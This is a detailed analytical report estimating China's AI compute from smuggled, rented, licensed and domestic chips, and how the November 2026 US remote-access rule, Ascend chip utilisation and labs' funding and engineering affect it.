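The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI based its model of the dealer market on the same work. Most of the gap between Epoch AI and ChinaTalk comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were of the B200's generation, each with the computing power of several older chips, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share. News can also change the estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose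 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public.

Customs records offer a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on dealers or detection rates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap this wide is unusual. At the prices in the Supermicro case or in the Financial Times's reporting on the Chinese black market, that sum would have bought 140,000 to 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone, if it was all spent on chips. Some of those chips may also appear in Epoch AI's list of cases, so the two figures can't be added together, but the customs gap makes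 the bottom of Epoch AI's range look too low.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent B200s even though they can't import them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the region's planned capacity under five- to seven-year contracts.

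Known deals like these give a lower bound on the total, which King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put at about 670,000 H100e. King's upper bound is about 9 million, which is an estimate of all the compute that anyone in the world could rent. King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Excluding chips that went to China or to companies with no cloud business left 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier labs use left 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers left 9 million. China could be renting that much only if it were the sole customer of nearly every commercial cloud, outside the big labs' contracts. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if press reports are accurate. It remains uncertain because cloud providers don't tell the public or, as far as King knows, the US government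 how much they rent to Chinese firms.

ChinaTalk's estimate lies between the two, at 1,026,000 H100e with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk adds up the clusters that Chinese firms are known to use abroad, then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The largest and least certain of the known clusters is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The multiplier is a judgement, much like Epoch AI's detection rate for smuggling.

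Chinese labs can probably use this compute for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre, but the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the data centre. A lab can send its data there once and collect the finished model at the end. The reports of Alibaba and ByteDance training in South-East Asia also suggest they can. Chinese rules restricting the export of some user data are a more plausible obstacle.

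Two other figures help test the overall count. A companion ChinaTalk article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, works backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models and also arrives at about 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips. Nick Corvino, who wrote it, calls the method largely guesswork and says the two estimates could both be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader of the first article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops by the end of 2025, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is half as fast as at 8 bits, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only 800,000.

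### The rental rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, American law restricted who could own advanced chips much more strictly than who could use them. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips, even for a data centre outside China, but could rent them from a Malaysian or American owner without one. Guidance issued on 31 May confirmed the licence requirement, which dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

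The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, extends the licence requirement to chips for data centres anywhere that supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The agency reviews applications case by case. The requirement also covers chips already abroad, so an owner who later starts renting them to Chinese customers needs a licence too.

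Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP in total, counted across all data centres that are linked to work as one. Using the H100's score:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The limit is equivalent to about 300 B200s. Tencent's deal in Japan is some fifty times larger. A small company or research group can therefore still rent what it needs, but the limit covers every large deal that journalists have reported.

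Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about whether such arrangements were legal in the past are contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. How much this matters depends mostly on ByteDance, whose apps rely on recommendations and which is the customer for the largest rented cluster in ChinaTalk's count. No public estimate splits its rented chips between recommendations and language models. A licensing officer would also struggle to check from outside which of the two a chip was running.

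To discourage smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports, so an American cloud company can send chips to its own data centre in Johor without this licence. It does need a licence under the rental provision if Chinese customers use more than the threshold there.

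The rule could affect a very large share of China's foreign compute, depending on how the US government handles the applications. If it refused them all, Chinese labs could lose most of the 670,000 to 1 million H100e they probably rent, apart from the recommender systems. For comparison, the US cap on H200s would have allowed them about 850,000 H100e.

### Adding up the channels

The table uses ChinaTalk's figures for the stock of chips around the end of 2025 because they are the only published count that covers every channel with one method. The figures for 2026 come from Nvidia's reported sales and Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese production.

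| Source | Stock at about the end of 2025 (H100e, estimated) | 90% range | Added in 2026 (H100e, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | About 90,000 by 25 October |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | No estimate |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | No estimate |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | About 1.1 million in the full year |
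| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Imported compute makes up 68% of the total, or 70% with Epoch AI's figure for smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's. Excluding rented chips, the imported share is about half. The domestic row also includes chips with foreign parts, since most of Huawei's processors up to 2025 came from TSMC.

Epoch AI has published two figures for China's share of the world's AI compute, and they differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. The group's customs-based estimate from October 2026 says that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. The lower figure covers only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought openly, while the higher one includes everything China makes for itself. With a world total of about 20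 million H100e, the missing pieces nearly close the gap:

| Chips counted | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips and Huawei's | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips, at Epoch AI's median | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Plus those of the smaller Chinese makers | 2.02 million | 10% |

The two shares match partly by luck, because the customs estimate extends to a later date than the ownership estimate and it is unclear how many smuggled chips appear in customs records. China's recorded imports of servers from Malaysia suggest that some do. Neither share includes rented compute. Adding another million H100e would raise China's share to about 15%.

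By late October 2026, China had obtained about 90,000 H100e from H200s, about a tenth of the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei over the full year. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, had forecast that China would gain 2.4 times as much compute from H200s as from Huawei's Ascends in 2026. He expected legal H200s to supply about 60% of the compute China acquired that year and Ascends about 25%, with the rest coming from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad.

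Beijing's refusal to let the chips in explains most but not all of the shortfall. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had crossed the border, H200s would have made up 44% of the combined total for H200s and Ascends, including those already delivered, still well short of 60%. Grunewald expected a shortage of HBM to hold Huawei back, but Huawei got around part of it by putting slower memory in half of its chips.

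The largest unknown for 2026 is smuggling. If it continued at Epoch AI's estimated pace for 2025, about 480,000 H100e a year, foreign chips would make up roughly a third of the compute China added inside its borders. Epoch AI thinks the recent break-up of several large smuggling operations may have reduced smuggling, but Chinese buyers have as much reason as ever to pay for smuggled chips because legal H200 sales have failed.

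## How much training can a domestic chip do compared with an imported one?

H100e counts only peak speed, so how much training a chip really does also depends on its utilisation:

utilisation = (tokens processed per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

A token is a word or a piece of one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, estimates the operations per token at roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses to process that token, plus some extra for long texts. It recommends aiming for utilisation above 40% and looking for faults if it falls below 30%.

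Reflection, an American AI company, has published enough numbers about its Beam model to work through a whole run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sparse model, also known as a mixture of experts. It has 501 billion parameters, but only 23.4 billion of them work on any one token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, using 6,144 chips of Nvidia's B300 generation. Each has a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the run would have taken less than three days. But average utilisation was 18%, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that counted towards the final model:

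3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6,144 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.18 × 0.77) ≈ 1.7 million seconds ≈ 20 days

The real run took 21.9 days.

### What slows a chip down

Huawei's Ascend 910C often has to wait for memory. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, profiles the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on this chip. Large matrix multiplications kept the circuits that perform them busy more than 90% of the time. But the attention steps, in which the model picks out the relevant parts of a long text, took about a quarter of the computing time, and in the slowest of them the arithmetic circuits worked less than 10% of the time while the chip moved data around. China Telecom's engineers describe the same weakness in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). To suit the chip, they built their model with 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, so that more of the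 work was plain matrix multiplication, and training sped up by about 10%.

Chips also have to exchange results, which took up 52% of device time in the Shenzhen profile. Some of this overlapped with useful computing, so the loss was smaller than 52%. Each processor had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers had to split each layer of the model across several of them, which made the problem worse. Slow links also affect Nvidia clusters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, scattering a job at random over a cluster of 512 Nvidia-type GPUs can make it two to three times slower.

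Breakdowns also reduce training time. Reflection's run stopped and recovered 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the time for utilisation to return to normal. In 19 cases the job crashed again before utilisation had recovered. Fixes made during the run raised the productive share of the time from 73% to 92%. No Chinese lab has published comparable figures for a large Ascend run. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, assumes a productive share of 40% to 75%. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but without a starting figure we can't tell how often runs still fail.

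The fourth drag is software. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free programming framework, and a lower layer of software turns their code into instructions for the chip. For Nvidia chips that layer is CUDA, which has accumulated fast, well-tested code for common operations over two decades. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN, and a plug-in called torch_npu lets PyTorch code run on them. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that Chinese developers still complain of serious usability problems with CANN.

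Immature software lowers utilisation because the compilers for Ascend often fail to fuse many small operations into a few large ones, as a good compiler does. In the Shenzhen profile, a single training step launched more than 200,000 small programs, each of which had to be started separately and made its own trips to memory. *TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewrote Ascend programs using the way Nvidia's software organised the same task as a guide. This made training 1.7 times as fast on average across four workloads, so an untuned Ascend program can lose about 40% of its potential speed.

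### Two clusters with the same H100e

Suppose two clusters, one of Nvidia chips and one of Ascends, each have 20,000 H100e and each train a model using 10²⁵ operations. At 16-bit precision, both have a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. ByteDance reached 55.2% utilisation on Nvidia chips in *MegaScale* (2024), and Huawei reached 30% on Ascends in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). At those rates, the Nvidia cluster would finish in 11 days and the Ascend cluster in 19 or 20, not counting breakdowns.

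That comparison is unfair to Ascend, because ByteDance trained a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token, and Huawei trained a sparse one. Sparse models do less arithmetic for each piece of data they move, so they usually have lower utilisation on any chip. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports utilisation above 50% for a dense model.

| Chips | Model | Utilisation (measured by the developer) | Days for the run (illustrative) |
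|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Dense, 175 billion parameters (*MegaScale*) | 55% | 11 |
| Ascend | Dense, 135 billion (*Pangu Ultra*) | Just over 50% | 12 |
| Ascend 910C | Sparse, 1.6 trillion, after tuning (*SLAI T-Rex*) | 34% | 17 |
| Ascend | Sparse, 718 billion (*Pangu Ultra MoE*) | 30% | 19 |
| Nvidia B300 | Sparse, 501 billion, in steady running (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | 21% | 28 |
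| Ascend 910C | Sparse, 1.6 trillion, before tuning (*SLAI T-Rex*) | 12% | 50 |

Ascend chips reach about the same share of their peak speed as Nvidia chips on dense models, and on sparse models the best Ascend figures are higher than Reflection's. A B300 can still do much more training than an Ascend at a lower share of its peak, because that peak is several times higher. The higher peak also makes it harder to keep the chip supplied with data. Reflection had never released an open-weight model before, and larger American labs may do better. But nothing in the table suggests that a well-run Ascend cluster wastes far more of its peak than a well-run Nvidia one.

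Ascend users risk ending up with the low utilisation in the bottom row. The open-source recipe for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a utilisation of 11.67%, which the Shenzhen team nearly tripled without changing the hardware. Huawei's engineers started from 18.9% on their sparse model, while ByteDance started from about 41% using Megatron-LM, a standard package for Nvidia chips. Some of this gap comes from comparing dense and sparse models, but utilisation also appears lower on AMD's chips. *Democratizing AI* (2025) lists a trillion-parameter run at 32% on AMD chips and one at 52% on Nvidia's. Nvidia users seem to get decent utilisation fairly easily, while users of other chips need specialists.

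Cunningham finds a much larger gap. In that model, a GB300, Nvidia's system built around the B300, delivers eight to ten times as much training as a 910C or 950DT, although its peak speed is only about five times the 950DT's. An Ascend H100e would then do about 50–60% as much training as an Nvidia H100e. This would require the Nvidia cluster to use 1.6 to 2 times as large a share of its peak speed for training as the Ascend cluster does, and the published figures for sparse models don't show such a difference. The gap could still come from breakdowns, for which Chinese labs publish no data. The evidence is consistent with a tuned Ascend cluster doing anywhere from half as much training per H100e as an Nvidia cluster to roughly the same amount.

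### What Chinese labs have run on domestic chips

The stages of building and using a model place different demands on chips. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens, needs the most arithmetic and requires thousands of chips to stay synchronised for weeks. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the trained model's parameters using chosen examples, needs far less computing, but the chips must still synchronise at every step. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from a score, and most of the compute goes into generating the attempts. Like serving users, this work depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and separate groups of chips can do it independently.

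Huawei has run every stage of training on its own Ascend chips. It pre-trained Pangu Ultra on 8,192 of them in early 2025, then fine-tuned it and applied reinforcement learning. A month later it reported training the larger Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascends and rated the result as comparable to DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of the time. Huawei's engineers know the hardware better than any customer, and they simulated about 10,000 model designs to find one that suited it. Huawei also sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

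In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a training run for its next model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend chips for serving. The article gave few technical details, so it is unclear whether the cause was memory, links between chips, hardware breakdowns or software.

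DeepSeek released a preview of that next generation, V4, on 24 April 2026, and people have argued since about which chips trained it. DeepSeek said it had optimised the model for Ascend, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training, but Huawei did not specify which stage. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that this is enough to serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend, and the lab still appears to keep Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

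A different team fine-tuned V4 on Ascend. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported a Shenzhen government announcement that Huawei and several local institutes had updated all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. A later technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute supports a more modest claim about stability. Its long run used the smaller V4-Flash on 128 processors and completed 800 steps without a numerical failure.

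The largest claim for domestic chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes a sparse model of 1.6 trillion parameters, pre-trained on more than 35 trillion tokens without rolling back to an earlier saved state. Meituan says the cluster had more than 50,000 accelerators but has not said who made them. *LongCat 2.0*, a blog post by the software company eesel AI, notes that Meituan's technical write-up never uses the words "domestic" or "Chinese" and refers instead to "alternative hardware platforms".

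Most observers assume the chips are Huawei's, but they disagree about which model Meituan used. Meituan said each accelerator had much less memory than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H800. Cunningham concludes that this rules out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and suggests the older 910B, which has 64. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that others inferred the 910C from the same clue. Meituan's description could fit either chip, because a 910C is two processors in one package with 64 gigabytes each, and the Shenzhen team counts each processor as a separate device. If Meituan used 910Cs and counted the same way, it had about 25,000 packages. Either way, the compute is roughly 19,000 H100e.

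Cunningham estimates that training LongCat-2.0 used about 10²⁵ operations, which would take 33 days on that cluster at Huawei's 30% utilisation. In outside tests, the model performed level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, below the frontier. The training run is still the best evidence that a Chinese company other than Huawei can pre-train a very large model without Nvidia chips, though Meituan hasn't published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate.

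That same month Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, listed five models trained at least partly on domestic chips: LongCat-2.0, the fine-tuned V4-Pro, GLM-Image, BitCPM-CANN and EvoPhys-World. Shen wrote that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. China Telecom has since pre-trained a sparse model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. It trained another, with 29 billion parameters, entirely on Ascend, and says a trillion-parameter run is under way.

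Domestic chips are most competitive at serving models, and Chinese companies already use them widely for it. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 has only 2.9 to 3.3 times the serving throughput of an Ascend 950DT and uses about the same energy per token. But the domestic software is behind even for serving. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, is a separate codebase with only some of the Nvidia version's features.

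### The cost of switching

A lab that moves to Ascend has to redo much of its engineering. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of South China Morning Post reporting, cites one researcher's estimate that this adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense. The extra work depends heavily on the model. Moving a widely used open model such as DeepSeek's may take a few developers several extra weeks, because they can see the code and copy what others have done. A difficult migration of a closed system could take about ten engineers more than half a year.

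Ten engineers for half a year is a small expense for a company that spends billions on chips. The delay matters more, since a project planned for six months would take at least nine. Much of the delay should happen only once, because a lab doesn't have to move its tools again. But labs keep changing their model designs, and each new design needs new low-level code. DeepSeek's sparse attention was the slowest part of the Shenzhen profile partly because it was new. Nvidia's much larger community of developers usually writes fast code for a new design sooner.

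### What one domestic site can train

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives a sense of how much compute China can assemble in one place with domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that the site's Ascend 910B and 910C chips are equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, and that it draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. The site has about 7% of the compute of the largest American one.

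The table assumes that Huawei devoted the whole site to one run at 30% utilisation and uses both ends of Cunningham's range for productive time. The 10²⁶ figure is the reporting threshold that the US government set in 2023.

| Run | Operations (estimated) | Days if 75% of the time is productive | Days if 40% is productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 12 |
| Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 15 | 29 |
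| US reporting threshold of 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 64 | 120 |

The site could therefore pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, which Western commentators have described as frontier-class, in two to four weeks. In practice it would take longer, because the chips sit in three buildings in two separate zones. The largest building holds about half of them, so a run confined to it would take about twice as long. Cunningham puts the final run at a fifth or less of a project's total compute, with the rest going to experiments and later training. At a fifth, a whole project of K3's size would occupy all of Horinger for two and a half to five months.

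At the same utilisation, the largest American site could do the 10²⁶ run in four to nine days. Horinger will grow slowly. Epoch AI expects it to reach about 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building for 100,000 Ascend chips should open.

### Why the gap might shrink

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 supernode tightly links 384 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack. Its peak speed is about 290 H100e, against about 180 for a rack of B200-generation chips. The fast links clearly help sparse models, which constantly send tokens from chip to chip. In the Shenzhen profile, that traffic took up less than 8% of device time on a CloudMatrix. Meituan says that organising its cluster into similar large groups raised pre-training throughput by roughly 30%. However, estimates cited by Bruegel put CloudMatrix's energy use at two to four times Nvidia's for the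 same output. That matters less in China, where Bruegel counts cheap energy among the government's supports for domestic chipmakers.

New number formats should help too. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit format that roughly doubles the arithmetic a chip can do in a second. The 910C can't train in FP8, so it uses 16-bit numbers, at about 0.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Ascend 950 supports FP8 and reaches about 10¹⁵. A lab that trains in FP8 would get about a third more peak speed from a 950 than from a 910C, although the 950 ranks lower in H100e. Nvidia's chips also support FP8, and a B300 using it has a peak speed six or seven times the 910C's but only about five times the 950's.

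CANN is also improving. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would make the toolkit open source, and has recruited Chinese labs and universities to work on it. AI agents may speed this up by writing the low-level code that Ascend lacks. The Shenzhen team had an agent rewrite 14 slow operations, which made them twice as fast on average and one nearly 12 times as fast. The same agent sped up the steps in DeepSeek's sparse attention by only 9% to 24%, because they spend most of their time moving data. The 950DT has faster memory and would suit those steps better, but Huawei can make relatively few of them.

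## Could Chinese labs put more imported chips to use?

A chip helps a lab only if the lab can put it to use. Management researchers have long studied why some firms gain more than others from the same outside technology. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title phrase as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, and argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one study it cites, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Firms that do their own research likewise get more out of other people's research. The ability also builds on itself, so a firm that neglects a field early may never catch up in it.

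Cohen and Levinthal's concept of absorptive capacity concerns knowledge, but using chips also takes buildings, electricity and money. To put more imported chips to use, a lab needs engineers who know the tools, data centres with enough power, money, the ability to gather chips in one place, and permission to buy them. A lab that lacks any one of these can't use more chips.

### Engineers who know the tools

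Chinese labs' main strength in putting more imported chips to use is their engineers' years of experience with Nvidia chips. The H200 runs the same CUDA software as the H100 and H800, so a lab that has used either would have little new to learn.

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examines what six leading Chinese companies ask of applicants. One ByteDance posting sought someone to speed up its system for serving models, using CUDA and an Nvidia software library. Another gave priority to people who knew Ascend or Cambricon chips. A company might advertise for CUDA engineers because it is short of them, so the postings are weaker evidence of skill than the models the labs have already trained on Nvidia hardware.

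The postings also suggest that Chinese labs hire less experienced engineers, which may be a weakness. American labs asked for 5.5 years of experience on average. Chinese labs asked for 1.6, or 3.4 if we count only the postings that state a number, and they hire many people straight from university. That may not matter for writing code, but engineers learn to keep tens of thousands of chips running for weeks mainly by doing it. Meituan's run on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators suggests that Chinese engineers are learning this. The analyst Paul Triolo says such a run "would have been inconceivable" when the controls began in October 2022 (Fortune, 2026).

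### Data centres and power

Alibaba and ByteDance have run their own data centres for years. Start-ups mostly rent from companies like these, but Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot were all hiring people to build, buy or run their own data centres.

Electricity is unlikely to be a national obstacle. Huawei's Horinger site draws 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each. Nvidia chips need less power for the same work, so this rate gives a high estimate for the 850,000 H200s that the American cap would allow:

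850,000 × 2.1 kilowatts ≈ 1.8 gigawatts

China has more than 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, but a lab also needs a finished data center with a grid connection, and there is no public count of how many are available. The clearest power problem is in Hong Kong, where Beijing has told companies to keep most of their H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the city can't power them.

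### The idle data centres of 2024 and 2025

The best evidence that China could not use more chips is that it seemed to waste many of those it had. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited estimates from two Chinese outlets that up to 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. That July, Reuters reported that data centres were using about 20% to 30% of their capacity.

Both reports described a rush to build data centres after the release of ChatGPT. Local governments wanted AI projects, and companies with no background in AI built sites they hoped to rent out. Many chose western provinces, where power is cheap but the distance from users slows responses. They had expected to rent out their chips for pre-training, but many smaller Chinese companies stopped pre-training once they could build on strong open-weight models. The sites also held a mixture of chips that needed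 different software and so were hard to combine.

Cohen and Levinthal's theory fits this episode well. The owners who struggled were newcomers who did not know how to choose, place and run the hardware, while experienced labs were short of compute. The idle sites are therefore evidence of weak absorption by their owners, but not much evidence about ByteDance or DeepSeek. They do show that the same shipment could be much less useful if it went to inexperienced buyers.

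Since then, the spare capacity seems to have disappeared, at least at the big companies. GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive said in May that nearly all of the company's server cards were in use. By the end of October, according to one of AsiaOne's anonymous sources, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, compared with the $27,000 assumed earlier for a licensed H200, and buyers would not pay that much unless they had work for the chips.

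### Money

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The table gives annualised figures (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) from 张's Chinese summary of that research, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 (estimated) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
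| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | About $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | About $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, and both companies have much larger businesses to draw on.

Chinese labs earn little partly because they give their models away. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash as an open-weight model in August, other companies began serving it within hours. Twenty days later, 26 other companies were serving it, 8 of them at lower prices than Z.ai's, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had fallen from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. A shortage of chips also limits revenue, because a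 company whose servers are full can't take on more customers. Extra chips would ease that shortage but wouldn't reduce the price competition.

Revenue is a poor guide to what these companies can spend, however. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, by an American research firm, forecasts that Chinese AI investment will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan, or $139 billion, and pass $190 billion in 2027. That is only 15–20% of the American level, but it is a lot of money compared with the price of the H200s on offer:

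850,000 × $27,000 ≈ $23 billion

The whole American allowance would therefore cost about a sixth of what China is spending this year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

This spending is straining the big companies' finances. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the cash left after paying for operations and investments) fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the Rhodium report. Tencent's turned negative for the first time in the second quarter, but NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2* reports that 51 billion of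 the 59 billion yuan it invested went on advance payments for computing power. Much of the strain therefore comes from paying for compute in advance. The credit-rating firm Moody's expects cash flow to fall sharply in 2026 and 2027 but notes that Chinese providers have paid for much of the new spending from their own earnings and reserves (Caixin Global, 2026).

Start-ups depend on investors instead. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan privately in 2025, then 179 billion yuan (nearly $27 billion) from stock market listings and private investors in the first eight months of 2026. Investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. The start-ups would quickly lose this funding if investors lost confidence. But Z.ai's annualised revenue grew from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion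 in August, so the start-ups may depend on investors less in future.

### Gathering chips in one place

Some ways of importing compute make it much easier than others for a lab to bring chips together in one cluster. A company that rents abroad gets a cluster that is already assembled. Smuggled chips often arrive in small batches through dealers, though some of the largest alleged diversions involved whole server orders. Licensed H200s can go straight to a buyer's data centre, but buyers have so far received too few to build a large cluster.

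ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer of 2026. If a company put all of them on one job at 30% utilisation, without breakdowns, a run the size of Kimi K3's would take:

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 8 million seconds ≈ 93 days

The American limit per customer is reportedly 75,000 or 100,000 chips, which would cut the time to about 12 or 9 days. Ten thousand chips are therefore useful for experiments and medium-sized models, but a lab would need far more to train a model like K3 several times a year.

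### Beijing's permission

A Chinese company needs approval from both the US and Chinese governments to import an H200. Early in 2026, Beijing authorised about 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Wang and Delach's review of the Chinese debate, *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. The companies had not yet placed orders when Beijing began considering a rule that would tie each purchase to a quota of domestic chips. By July, The Information was reporting that Beijing would allow fewer than 200,000, for training only, and wanted companies to serve their users on Chinese processors. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while the government kept self-sufficiency as its goal.

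The first sizeable shipments of H200s reached the mainland in August. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had to approve each purchase. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the United States had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but that Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow.

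Wang and Delach also found people in China who favor buying imported chips. These people argue that the country has plenty of engineers and ideas but too little compute, so refusing good chips slows every training run and leaves the United States further ahead.

People who would refuse the chips worry most about dependence. The United States cut off the H20 in April 2025 after Chinese companies had built systems around it, and could do the same with the H200. Chinese regulators have also questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" that would let outsiders monitor its chips or shut them down. Nvidia denies that any exist.

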